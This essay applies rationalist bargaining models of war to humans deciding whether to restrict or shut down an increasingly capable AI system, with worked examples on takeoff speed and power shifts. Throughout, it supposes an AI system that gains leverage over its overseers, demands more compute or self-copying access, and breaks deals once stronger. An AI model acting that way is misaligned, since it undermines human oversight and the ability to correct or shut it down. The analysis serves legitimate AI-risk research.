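# How the speed and visibility of AI capability growth shape incentives for preventive action

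## The bargaining model of conflict and the idea of an AI takeoff

Preventive action is a step that one party takes now, at some loss to itself, to stop another party from becoming stronger later. Historians and political scientists know it mainly from relations between states, where a declining power sometimes goes to war with a rising one while it still can. The growth of artificial intelligence raises the same problem. Suppose the people who run an AI system can still switch it off or limit what it does, but learn that within a year or two it will be much stronger than they are. They do not know whether its goals match theirs. If they act now, they lose whatever the system would have done for them, but if they wait, they may lose the ability to act. They could also try to negotiate an arrangement with it that gives each side part of what it wants.

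In the main case considered here, humans are the declining party and the AI system is the rising party. Preventive action takes two forms: restriction, which limits the system's training, access or use, and shutdown, which ends its operation. The window is the period in which humans can still do either without unacceptable losses but expect to lose that ability. In the second case, a state watches a rival's AI programme pull ahead. Political scientists built bargaining theory for states. Extending it to AI systems, as the philosopher Simon Goldstein does, also requires assuming that such a system has goals and can keep or break a deal.

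### A costly lottery over a pie of size 1

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why two sides fight instead of reaching a settlement. War is costly, so both would be better off agreeing beforehand to whatever division the fighting would produce.

His model has two parties, A and B, who must divide a pie of size 1. In a peaceful deal A gets *x* and B gets 1 − *x*. If they fight, A wins the whole pie with probability *p*, B wins it with probability 1 − *p*, and they pay costs *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. "Power" in this model means only that probability, a party's chance of prevailing if force settles the dispute. Fighting is therefore worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B, and both parties prefer every deal that satisfies

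*p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> < *x* < *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

This is the bargaining range. Its width, *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, is the value that fighting would destroy, so the range is never empty as long as fighting destroys any value.

In Fearon's example, two players can split $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum at even odds. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so neither accepts less than $30, and both do better than by fighting if each gets between $30 and $70.

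The result assumes that *p* has a true value, even if the parties disagree about it, that neither party likes gambling for its own sake, and that what is in dispute can be divided finely enough for some split to fall within the range. Fearon considers all three assumptions undemanding for states. The third looks less safe when shutdown is an option, because a system is either running or not, although partial limits on its access, tasks or computing power make some intermediate deals possible again.

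The cost terms measure costs relative to what a party would gain by winning, so a party that cares little about the stakes has a high cost term even if it expects little damage. For humans who can still switch a system off, *p*, their chance of prevailing, is close to 1, and most of the cost is the loss of the system's work. As the system improves, *p* can fall, and the loss from doing without the system probably grows.

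### Why rational parties still fight

If both sides would always do better with some deal than by fighting, something must keep rational parties from reaching one. Fearon found two obstacles convincing: each side may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it, or the sides may be unable to commit to keeping a deal. He thought a third obstacle, that some stakes cannot be divided, was coherent but weak. Robert Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, prefers to treat it as a kind of commitment problem.

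The first obstacle is private information that its holder has reason to misrepresent. If each player in the $100 example feels sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split gives both that much. Both would gain by sharing what they know and agreeing on the odds, but each also wants a good deal and so has reason to mislead the other. A weak player gains by claiming to be strong, so the other player learns nothing from a claim that a weak player could make as easily as a strong one. A strong player may prefer to hide its strength if showing it would help the opponent prepare.

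Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders thought victory almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had a much better intelligence service and knew how much a decade of reform had improved its army. It could not correct the Russian estimate, because Russia would not have believed an unsupported claim, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

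*Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of the formal literature, distinguishes private information about preferences, such as how much a party minds the damage from fighting, from private information about capabilities. If only preferences are private and there is no advantage in striking first, a split in proportion to strength satisfies every type of player, and a simple procedure can keep the peace. If capabilities are private, no procedure can guarantee peace, because strong players must get more than weak ones, and only a risk of war attached to the larger claim stops weak players from posing as strong. An AI system whose abilities its operators cannot measure falls under the second case.

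The second obstacle is a commitment problem. A deal would benefit both parties, but at least one of them will have reason to break it later, and the other knows this. Suppose the two players divide $100 every year and agree on $50 each. Next year one player's chance of winning a fight will rise from 50 to 80 percent. Fighting will then be worth $60 to the rising player and nothing to the declining one, so the bargaining range will be $60 to $100 for the rising player, which excludes the even split. The rising player may have sincerely promised to stay at $50, but once stronger it would do better to fight than to keep the promise, and no court can enforce the deal. The declining player can anticipate this and may prefer to fight now, at even odds. Whether it does depends on the size of the shift relative to the costs of fighting, and on how much the rising player can hand over beforehand.

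The commitment problem can arise even when both players know this year's odds and next year's, and both want to avoid a fight. Better information about a rising party can therefore remove the uncertainty that leads to conflict without solving the commitment problem.

Powell suspects that commitment problems explain long conflicts better than private information does, because a quarter of civil wars last a decade or more, and after a few years of fighting the two sides usually know each other's strength well enough. He calls this a hunch and allows that private information may matter more when a conflict begins. The beginning is probably the more relevant stage for humans deciding whether to shut down an AI system, so evidence from long wars is of limited use here. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues more generally that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient,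 and that whether a particular dispute ends in war depends partly on chance.

### Preventive and pre-emptive action

Baliga and Sjöström define a pre-emptive war as one launched to forestall an immediate attack, and a preventive war as one launched to forestall an adverse shift in the balance of power. Pre-emption depends on a first-strike advantage. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers and no sheriff. Each prefers peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose A wins with probability *p*<sub>f</sub> if it strikes first and *p*<sub>s</sub> if it strikes second. Then only deals between *p*<sub>f</sub> − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>s</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub> can hold, and no deal can hold once *p*<sub>f</sub> − *p*<sub>s</sub> exceeds *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

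On Fearon's account, a declining party may act preventively because it fears the peace it will have to accept once the other has grown stronger. It need not have a first-strike advantage or expect an attack. Fearon gives the war over Kuwait as an example. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great leverage over the price of oil.

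Humans could act against an AI system pre-emptively or preventively. Operators act pre-emptively if they cut a system's network access because they see signs that it is about to break into other machines. They act preventively if they halt a training run because the next version might be too strong to restrain. They could have reason to do this even if they were confident that the next version would never attack anyone, because they would still have to accept its terms.

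Writers on AI do not always distinguish "preemptive" from "preventive" action. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that this prospect could push rivals to "take or threaten preemptive action". Under Baliga and Sjöström's definitions, action to stop a state from gaining such a lead would be preventive.

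### Takeoff and its four properties

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far more capable than humans. The idea behind it goes back to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion". Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is the usual reference on the timing of takeoff. According to *The Intelligence Explosion*, an online summary of the book, a slow takeoff would last decades, a moderate one months to years, and a fast one minutes to days.

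Bostrom described the rate of improvement as "optimization power" divided by "recalcitrance". Optimization power is roughly the skilled effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. He expected optimization power to rise during a takeoff and recalcitrance to fall, and concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not exclude a slow one. Because the equation is true by definition, his conclusion depends entirely on those two expectations. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of reading-group notes on the chapter, describes the argument as one of the most controversial in the book and expresses doubt that it holds.

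"Fast takeoff" can mean several things, and the bargaining model has different implications for each. These meanings differ in how fast capability grows, whether it jumps, how much of the growth becomes power, and who can see the growth.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) examines the equation that most recent models share, in which capability *A* grows at the rate *kA<sup>r</sup>*. If *r* = 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is above 1, the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, which few if any modellers take literally. Ord argues that the danger does not depend on such an explosion. If AI made AI research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay that applies Fearon's explanations to this period, argues that rapid change worsens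 both the commitment problem and the information problem between rival states. A state that gets far enough ahead need not fear retaliation for breaking a promise, and private information about technology becomes more plentiful and more valuable.

The average speed of capability growth does not determine the size of its jumps. Ord stresses that a system improves its successor in discrete rounds, and he calls the time each round takes the "generation time". If every round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period, and capability can in principle grow without limit within it. If rounds cannot get shorter than some minimum, that is impossible, however much each round adds. Ord thinks a minimum is very likely. Some improvements take seconds, such as a better software wrapper around an existing model, but others take months, such as a better training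 method, or decades, such as a successor to today's most advanced chip-making equipment. For a declining party, the generation time is also roughly the time available to respond to one step before the next arrives.

Growth in capability can also translate unevenly into growth in power. Ord uses chess to show how much the appearance of steady progress depends on the scale. A chess rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a conflict between humans and an AI system followed the same rule, that the system began at odds of 1 to 1,000, and that each generation multiplied its strength by ten. Its chance of prevailing would run 0.1, 1, 9, 50, 91 and 99 percent. Its rating would rise by the same amount each generation, but more than four-fifths of the shift in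 power would occur in the two generations that took its chance from 9 to 91 percent.

Nobody knows whether real conflict would follow such a rule, and there are reasons to think capability could translate into power either less or more strongly than the rule implies. Chan and colleagues note that even systems far beyond human ability might have to wait for experiments, supply chains and regulators before they changed much in the world. Similarly, Powell notes that a state that suffers a shock to its resources can spend more of what remains on arms, so a large shift in resources need not become a large shift in power. Humans could likewise put more into containment and defence as a system improves. But a modest lead could also become decisive, most plausibly in cyberspace, where action does not depend on factory production.

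Visibility is how early and how accurately one party can observe the level and growth of another's capabilities, and it differs between observers. Because AI companies use their newest systems internally first, they could automate much of their own research without outsiders knowing, as Chan and colleagues point out. The present level is also easier to see than future growth, so a company with excellent tests of its current model may still know little about next year's. Ord shows that without strong assumptions about the shape of the growth curve, measurements over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out that an explosion is under way, because the answer depends on how the process behaves over its whole course.

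A power shift can be gradual or sudden, and visible or hidden, which gives four combinations. "Gradual" and "sudden" here describe how fast power shifts, regardless of how fast benchmark scores change.

| | Visible to the declining party | Hidden from the declining party |
|---|---|---|
| **Gradual growth** | Power shifts in small steps, and the declining party can follow each one | Power shifts in small steps, and the declining party's estimate lags behind or misses them |
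| **Sudden growth** | Power shifts in one large step that the declining party can see coming | Power shifts in one large step that the declining party discovers late, or suspects and cannot confirm |

The same AI system can sit in different cells for different people. A developer that tests a model every week may see gradual growth, while a government that first encounters the model at its release sees a jump. Reaction time also matters, because six months is a long time for a company that can revoke access to a model in an afternoon but very little for a legislature.

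## How large and sudden a power shift must be before prevention pays

When two players split $100 every year and one is about to become much stronger, the other must compare fighting now with everything it can expect to receive after the shift. That comparison needs a model in which the players divide money repeatedly, not just once. The same model applies to humans facing an AI system and to a state facing a rival, although the evidence that people behave as it predicts comes from laboratory volunteers, states and political parties.

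### A stream of pies

Suppose that A, the rising party, and B, the declining party, divide a new pie of size 1 in every period. Both discount the future, so a pie one period away is worth δ of a pie today, where δ lies between 0 and 1. The whole stream is worth

*V* = 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

Either party can stop bargaining and fight, and the winner takes every pie from then on. A's chance of winning is *p*<sub>1</sub> now, rises to *p*<sub>2</sub> next period and stays there. If they fight, A loses a share *c*<sub>A</sub> of the stream's value *V*, and B loses a share *c*<sub>B</sub>. B can therefore secure (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub> − *c*<sub>B</sub>)*V* by fighting now, and A can secure (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *c*<sub>A</sub>)*V* by fighting next period.

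To keep B from fighting, A must offer it at least as much as B can secure by force. The most A can give up today is all of today's pie, which is worth 1. Anything more has to come from later pies, and A cannot bind itself over those. Once it is stronger it can get (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *c*<sub>A</sub>)*V* by fighting, so B has no reason to believe a promise that would leave A with less. The most B can count on later is the remainder, discounted by one period. B does better by fighting now if

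(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub> − *c*<sub>B</sub>)*V* > 1 + δ[*V* − (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *c*<sub>A</sub>)*V*].

Today's pie and the discounted later stream together make up the whole stream (1 + δ*V* = *V*), so this simplifies to

(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub> − *c*<sub>B</sub>)*V* + δ(*p*<sub>2</sub> − *c*<sub>A</sub>)*V* > *V*.

The first term is what B can secure by fighting now, and the second is the discounted value of what A can secure by fighting later. If they add up to more than the whole stream, no division can satisfy both parties.

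Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, stated this condition generally, for any two actors who divide a flow of benefits, cannot commit to future divisions, and can each use some wasteful form of power to lock in a share. He proved that if the condition holds somewhere along every course of play that avoids waste, then every equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone) involves waste. His examples include coups and secessionist civil wars. In the civil-war model, which is Fearon's, a government is occasionally weak for one period and will probably be strong again in the next. The government would promise the rebels years of regional autonomy, but it will have no reason to keep the promise once it recovers, so the rebels fight while it is weak.

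Dividing the condition by *V* and rearranging gives a form that is easier to use:

δ(*p*<sub>2</sub> − *c*<sub>A</sub>) − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*<sub>B</sub>.

When δ is close to 1, this becomes roughly *p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The right-hand side is the width of the bargaining range in the one-pie model. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, describes the condition as a shift in power within a single period that is larger than the bargaining surplus, the value the parties save by not fighting. Suddenness matters because the same total shift spread over many years may never meet this condition in any single period.

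### Why Fearon's threshold is lower

In Fearon's 1995 version a much smaller shift is enough. A makes a demand in every period, and B can only accept it or go to war. After the shift, A demands so much that B is barely willing to accept, which leaves B no better off than if it fought at its new, worse odds. Fearon counts B's cost of war as a one-off amount, here written *C*<sub>B</sub> and measured in pies, and finds that B attacks in the first period if

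δ*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *C*<sub>B</sub>(1 − δ)².

If the parties are patient, the right-hand side is close to zero, and almost any expected decline makes an attack worthwhile.

In his 2006 article, Powell changed this game so that the declining state, B, makes the offers. B offers A exactly what A could get by fighting and keeps everything saved by not fighting. Waiting is therefore worth more to B than in Fearon's game, and B prefers to attack only if the shift outweighs the total losses from fighting.

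Both versions assume that A gives up the entire first pie, which is the most it can offer to keep the peace. The thresholds differ because A gets all of the surplus afterwards in Fearon's game, whereas B gets it in Powell's. Powell's condition is therefore stricter, because when it holds, A cannot dissuade B from preventive action even on the terms most favourable to B. In actual bargaining, the two would probably share the surplus, so if only Fearon's condition holds, B's choice depends on how much it expects A to take. Humans seem unlikely to still be making take-it-or-leave-it offers to an AI system that had become much stronger than they were, so prevention may be worthwhile for them even when Powell's condition fails.

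### A jump from 0.1 to 0.7 in one year

An example with illustrative figures, not taken from any published source, shows how large the shift must be. Suppose that humans and an AI system dispute something worth 1 a year, such as control over a large block of economic output, and that both discount the future continuously at a yearly rate *r* of 0.05. The whole stream is then worth 1/0.05 = 20. Conflict costs each side 4, or 0.2 of that total. The system's chance of winning a conflict is 0.1 today and will be 0.7 in one year (*T* = 1).

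With continuous discounting, exp(−*rT*) takes the place of δ, and Powell's condition becomes

exp(−*rT*)(later power − 0.2) − present power > 0.2.

The left-hand side is 0.951 × 0.5 − 0.1, or about 0.38. That is well above 0.2, so no deal holds.

Measured in years of pie, humans can expect 0.9 × 20 − 4 = 14 if they fight now. If they wait, the best they can get is the whole pie for one year, followed by whatever the AI system cannot take by force. By then the system could secure 0.7 × 20 − 4 = 10 years of pie, which leaves 10 for humans, worth about 9.5 today. So waiting is worth at most 10.5, compared with 14 for fighting now. To make up the difference, the system would have to hand over another 3.5 years of pie at the start, when it is still weak and unlikely to own that much.

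Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

| Case | Left-hand side | Right-hand side | Can a deal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.38 | 0.20 | No |
| Conflict costs each side 2 years of pie | 0.47 | 0.10 | No |
| Conflict costs each side 6 years of pie | 0.28 | 0.30 | Yes, narrowly |
| Later power is 0.5 instead of 0.7 | 0.19 | 0.20 | Yes, narrowly |
| Discount rate is 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.08 | No |
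| Discount rate is 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.40 | Yes |

With the other figures unchanged, the break-even cost is about 5.8 years of pie for each side, and the break-even level of later power is about 0.52. If the rising party makes the offers, as Fearon assumes, a rise from 0.10 to 0.12 would be enough to make preventive action worthwhile. Between 0.12 and 0.52, the outcome depends on who sets the terms after the shift, so the two models agree only on very small and very large shifts.

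The discount rate has a large effect because the loss from conflict is fixed at 4 years of pie. Those 4 years are a small part of the total value for patient parties, but may be nearly half of it for impatient ones. Patience therefore favours prevention here, whereas in repeated games it usually favours cooperation.

The size of the shift required also depends on who bears the losses from fighting. In the example, each side loses 4 years of pie whether it wins or loses. In Powell's 2006 version, fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the prize, so the winner bears the whole loss, and for patient parties the condition becomes (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *d*) > *d*. If fighting destroys 40 percent of the prize, the same total loss as in the example, the shift has to exceed 0.67. The jump from 0.1 to 0.7 is too small, so a deal can hold. If fighting destroys half the prize or more,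 no shift is large enough. The result changes because humans, who would almost certainly win a conflict today, would bear nearly all of the damage. This assumption may be more realistic for shutdown, because humans' main loss would be the work of the system they had just defeated.

### Concessions that shift power, and the cost of standing guard

The power shifts discussed so far come from outside the bargain, as when a developer trains a stronger model or a rival's economy grows, but a concession can also shift power. Fearon's example is the Winter War of 1939, which followed Finland's refusal to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted to defend Leningrad. The Finns resisted largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. Even a small concession can then be worse than a fight, because it changes the odds in every later dispute. Powell showed that the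 condition for conflict is the same as before, namely that the concession must shift power by more than the bargaining surplus within one period.

Humans could face this problem if an AI system asked for more computing power or wider internet access in return for its cooperation. But Fearon adds in a note that war becomes possible only if the smallest feasible transfer greatly changes the odds, because otherwise the parties can trade in small pieces and adjust as they go. Humans can grant computing power in small amounts, but some kinds of access may be harder to divide, such as permission for a system to copy itself to machines its developer does not control.

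Prevention can also be worthwhile when power does not shift. Most bargaining models leave out the expense of maintaining the forces that deter an attack. Powell points out that a state may prefer to fight if deterring its opponent forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat once. In the worked example, suppose that the system's chance of prevailing stays at 0.1, but only as long as humans keep spending on containment. Humans can expect 14 of their 20 years of pie from fighting. If containment takes more than 30 percent of the pie every year, they keep less than that even if they concede nothing to the system. Lower containment costs would therefore reduce the incentive to shut a system down, even if they did not slow its growth.

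### Complete information does not remove the problem

The derivation, like the earlier $100 example, assumes that both parties know the odds and the costs. In the worked example, conflict destroys 8 of the 20 years of pie, and an enforceable contract would save all 8.

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that states that agree about their relative power are very unlikely to fight. Fearon's model of preventive war is a counterexample, since B attacks partly because the two states agree about how power will change. Suppose humans in the example wrongly expected the system's later power to be 0.4. The left-hand side of the test would be about 0.09, well under 0.2, so they would have reason to accept a deal. With a correct forecast of 0.7, they would have reason to act at once. A party that misses a coming shift makes a different kind of mistake, but better foresight does not always favour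 peace.

Powell's reading of the late 1930s is similar, although the uncertainty was about Hitler's aims more than Germany's strength. Britain and France made growing concessions while they were unsure what would satisfy him. After Germany occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, Britain became more confident that it faced an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy, and war became more likely as the uncertainty shrank. If uncertainty had been the whole problem, learning Hitler's aims would have told Britain and France what to offer. A few days before the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that he could see no "way of accommodating" Hitler if he really wanted to annex land in the east.

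Two changes to the model can restore peace without changing what anyone knows. First, B could commit to fight in the second period rather than give in to larger demands. A would then gain no leverage from its extra strength, and B would have no reason to attack in the first period. Fearon notes that this commitment is as hard for B as restraint is for A, because once the shift has happened B would rather yield. Second, A could give up some of its new strength. Under the old European practice of "compensation", a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make matching gains, which reduced their incentive to attack it. For an AI system the equivalent would be accepting limits on its growth, and those limits would have to hold even after the system became strong enough to remove them.

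### Laboratory games

In real disputes it is hard to tell whether a party fought because of a commitment problem or because it misjudged its opponent. Laboratory experiments can rule out misjudgment by giving the players full information. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) turned Fearon's model into a game that volunteers played for money. One player proposes how to divide a resource. Each time the other accepts, they may go on to another round. If the other rejects the offer, both pay a cost and a lottery awards the entire resource to one of them. Both players know the lottery's odds and that these will change.

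Tingley varied the probability that the game would continue, which acts as δ because a round that may never happen is worth less today. In a made-up case, the proposer's chance of winning the lottery is going to rise from 0.3 to 0.7. If there is a 40 percent chance of each further round, the left-hand side of Fearon's condition is 0.4 × 0.7 − 0.3 = −0.02, and the responder should accept a generous first offer. If the chance is 80 percent, the left-hand side is 0.26. The responder will then very probably have to bargain again from a weak position, so it should reject even an offer of the whole first pie unless the lottery is extremely expensive.

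As predicted, a higher probability of continuing made costly breakdowns more common, particularly once participants had some experience of the game. Tingley notes that most earlier experiments on repeated play used games like the prisoner's dilemma, where a longer future is supposed to encourage cooperation. A separate experiment by Michael McBride and Stergios Skaperdas, which used a different model, also found more conflict when the future mattered more. Finding the same pattern in two independent designs makes it less likely that a quirk of Tingley's rules produced the result.

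Experimenters can also assign the commitment problem itself at random, as Reed, Clark and colleagues (2016) did in *Bargaining in the shadow of a commitment problem* to estimate how it affects bargaining. Random assignment helps because historians cannot isolate this effect as easily, since states facing a rising rival usually differ from other states in many other ways.

Tingley's result supports one link in the argument about AI. People who understand a coming shift in power, and have no private information to worry about, do sometimes choose a wasteful conflict over a deal they expect to deteriorate. Officials deciding whether to shut down an AI system might do the same, but no one can tell them the odds of a conflict with it, as the experimenter told the players. The stronger player was also human, so the game provides no evidence on whether an AI system would use new leverage as the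 model assumes. The sums at stake were small, and the volunteers could reject an offer without having to persuade a company or a legislature to agree.

### Wars between states, and a statistical test from legislatures

Great powers have often had preventive motives for war. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between them from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest". But the political scientist Jack Levy argues that preventive considerations are rarely enough on their own to cause a war.

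The First World War shows how the two views can both be right. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia could in principle have promised restraint in the Balkans, where its ambitions threatened Austria-Hungary's stability, but Fearon considers such a promise so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. A stronger Russia would have been tempted to pursue a more aggressive policy, and Austria would have had to accept it. Yet at the start of the July crisis, German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. Fearon concludes that the expected shift in power made them much more willing to risk a war but did not by itself cause one. Operators who fear an increasingly capable AI system might likewise try risky half-measures before considering shutdown.

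The threshold is hard to test statistically. Researchers can count wars and estimate military strength, but the threshold depends on how strong leaders expected their states to be, the losses they expected from a war and how much they cared about later years. Tingley reviews attempts to measure this concern for later years and finds them weak. One study by David Bearce and colleagues used stand-ins such as economic growth, the time until the next election and the number of international organisations to which both states belonged. Economic growth could affect a government's willingness to fight in many ways unrelated to patience, so a correlation between growth and war would be hard to interpret.

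Powell thinks the strongest direct evidence for the mechanism comes from domestic politics. Rui de Figueiredo studied parties that hold office but expect to lose it. Such a party can protect its policies against repeal, for example by creating an agency whose procedures are subject to judicial review, but this makes the policies more rigid and so less useful to the party. In theory, a party that is usually out of power should be the most willing to accept this drawback. De Figueiredo found that in American state legislatures, politically weak fiscal conservatives were significantly more likely than strong ones to propose a line-item veto, which lets a governor strike out individual spending items. The finding supports the general logic of locking in an advantage before losing it. It is weaker evidence about how large a shift would justify a conflict with an AI system, because legislators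 can judge their prospects from past elections and the losing side survives to compete again.

Power may also shift too slowly between states to meet the condition. In an earlier book, Powell suggested that different rates of economic growth shift military power too little to explain war through this mechanism, though he thought it extremely hard to identify realistic parameter values in such simple models. If he is right, data on rising and declining states contain few shifts that would meet the condition. A low rate of preventive war in those data would then be weak evidence that humans would tolerate an AI system whose chance of prevailing was about to rise from 0.1 to 0.7 within a year.

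## When gradual growth allows step-by-step accommodation

If power between states shifts too slowly to cause preventive wars, slow growth in AI capabilities might also be safe. Suppose an AI system's chance of prevailing over humans rose by a few percentage points a year. Humans could concede a little more to it each year and might never have reason to shut it down. Whether this would work depends on what drives the growth and how long it lasts. The relevant models describe states, and the worked figures come from applying them to humans facing an AI system.

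### Conceding one slice at a time

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models two states that repeatedly divide territory that also gives them military strength. In each period, state A takes a share *x* of the territory, and state B either acquiesces or goes to war. If B acquiesces, A's chance of winning a war in the next period is *p*(*x*). If B fights at once, the odds still depend on the old division, because A has had no time to turn its gains into strength. A cannot commit to stopping after one gain, so one might expect B to fight over the first.

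Fearon proved that B does not fight if *p*(*x*) has no jumps, the states can divide the territory as finely as they like, and neither state likes gambling. When B makes a concession, it loses some future bargaining power but gains another period of peace in which to enjoy what it still holds. As long as power changes smoothly with territory, some demand is small enough for the gain to make up for the loss. A would also lose from a war, so it makes that demand and no larger one. The result is a long series of small concessions, which the strategist Thomas Schelling called "salami tactics".

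If a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, each slice has size *C*<sub>B</sub>(1 − δ)², where *C*<sub>B</sub> is B's one-off cost of war, measured in years of pie. With the worked example's costs (4 years of pie) and discount rate (0.05), and assuming it takes a year to turn a gain into strength, each slice is slightly under 1 percent of the total. An AI system that began with a tenth of the disputed resources would need about 63 years to reach seven-tenths and about 95 to take everything. If the resources had no effect on power, humans with the same costs would concede almost 20 percent at once. Concern for future bargaining power therefore greatly slows the declining party's concessions but does not stop them.

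A jump in *p*(*x*) can make war possible again. Fearon imagines two capitals with a river halfway between them, where a state that gains a foothold on the far bank can quickly overrun the other. B may then refuse to give up even a small strip on its own side, because losing it would decide every later dispute. He cites the Golan Heights as an example. War also requires A to be dissatisfied, meaning that it would rather fight than live with the present division for ever, since otherwise B can refuse without starting a war.

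Dividing concessions into small pieces does not always prevent war. If concessions come in units of a fixed size, however small, a sufficiently patient B will fight a dissatisfied A rather than give up a single unit. In that version of the model, the two sides stay at peace when they are roughly equal or extremely unequal, but fight when the imbalance is moderate. An AI system much weaker than humans would start in a peaceful range, but it might have to pass through the range that leads to war as it grew more capable.

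### Where the concessions stop

The end point depends on how strongly resources affect each side's odds of winning. Fearon calls a situation defence-dominant if a small shift in resources near an even split changes those odds only a little, and offence-dominant if it changes them a lot.

Under defence dominance, concessions lead to a stable division from almost any starting point. The conceding party loses power more slowly than it loses territory, so it grows less willing to concede more. Under offence dominance, each concession makes the next one harder to refuse, and the party that starts out clearly stronger ends up with everything or nearly everything, even if the weaker party makes all the offers. These patterns hold under almost any bargaining procedure in which either side can choose to fight in any period, as long as only one side makes concessions.

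In this model, offence dominance would favour humans because they start out ahead, so the AI system would be the one making concessions. But this relies on the model's assumption that power comes only from the resources a party holds. A system that became stronger through better training methods could overtake humans without receiving anything from them.

### Growth that continues whatever the parties agree

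The main objection to treating gradual growth as safe comes from models in which time alone shifts power. Krainin (2015) derived a sufficient condition for preventive war when power shifts over a long period. It implies that a relatively slow shift can cause war if it is persistent enough, and that the war may come only after a delay. Krainin uses the result to connect bargaining models with power transition theory, which explains great-power wars by long-term changes in relative strength.

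Stretching the rise in the one-year example shows how a slow shift can have this effect. The figures are again illustrative. The system's chance of winning now climbs evenly from 0.1 to 0.7 over *T* years. The costs and the discount rate are unchanged, and humans can now keep the whole pie for up to *T* years instead of one. No deal can hold if

exp(−0.05*T*) × (0.7 − 0.2) − 0.1 > 0.2.

Acting now is worth 14 years of pie to humans in every row of the table.

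| Length of the rise | Rise per year | Left-hand side (threshold 0.20) | Most that humans can get by waiting, in years of pie | Can a deal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.60 | 0.38 | 10.5 | No |
| 5 years | 0.12 | 0.29 | 12.2 | No |
| 10 years | 0.06 | 0.203 | 13.9 | No, narrowly |
| 20 years | 0.03 | 0.08 | 16.3 | Not ruled out |

Prevention is worthwhile only if the growth takes less than about 10.2 years. If it takes five years, prevention is worthwhile even though no single yearly step would justify it. In the first year the system's power rises from 0.10 to 0.22, and the test for that year alone gives 0.951 × (0.22 − 0.2) − 0.1, or about −0.08, far below the threshold. The one-year test is misleading because it treats 0.22 as the system's final level. Humans know that four more steps will follow, and the most the system can offer in compensation each year is that year's pie.

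How long a rise must take to count as "gradual" depends heavily on patience, even when both sides agree on the odds and the costs. At a discount rate of 0.02, the test rules out a deal unless the rise takes more than 60 years. At 0.10, a deal remains possible even with the original one-year rise.

A rise over 20 years also does not guarantee peace, because the test assumes that humans will later get the most favourable terms possible. If the system instead sets the terms throughout, as in Fearon's 1995 game, humans can tolerate a rise of only about 1.5 percentage points a year at the start. The same climb from 0.1 to 0.7 would then need to take about 40 years. If the climb takes between 10 and 40 years, the outcome depends on how the two sides expect to share the surplus.

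Delayed war is possible when growth starts slowly and then speeds up. Suppose the system's power stays at 0.1 for 15 years and jumps to 0.7 in the sixteenth. Today the left-hand side is only 0.12, because the jump is so far away. Just before the jump it is 0.38, as in the original example, so no deal can last through the jump. Humans do best to wait until then to act, since their odds do not worsen in the meantime and they keep the benefits of peace. A long calm period can therefore end in a shutdown that both sides could have predicted from the start.

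### Who controls the pace

Fearon's 1996 result and Krainin's are compatible because the power shift has a different cause in each model. In Fearon's model, power shifts only when resources change hands, so the declining party can slow the shift by refusing larger demands. In Krainin's, the growth comes from outside the bargain, and refusal does not slow it. With the example's costs, humans in Fearon's model would let the system's power rise by a little less than 1 percentage point a year. In the 20-year case, it rises by 3 points a year even if they refuse its demands.

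AI capability growth is partly chosen and partly imposed from outside. A larger training run requires chips, electricity and a decision to go ahead, so humans acting together could treat each run as a concession and decide how much more power to hand over. A single company or government has less control, because if it refuses to train the next system, a competitor may train one anyway. Step-by-step accommodation therefore depends on coordination among humans as well as on their relations with the AI system. For a state watching a rival's AI programme, most of the growth is outside its control, except where the rival depends on it for chips or other supplies.

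### Trading away future strength

If growth continues by itself, the parties can still bargain over its sources. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) modeled two states that bargain over a territory and, separately, over the military resources that determine each side's odds of winning a war. He proved that in this model they never fight, however large or rapid the shift in power would otherwise have been. The rising state avoids war by handing over capabilities today, which leaves it too weak tomorrow to demand more than the other side would accept, so it does not have to promise restraint.

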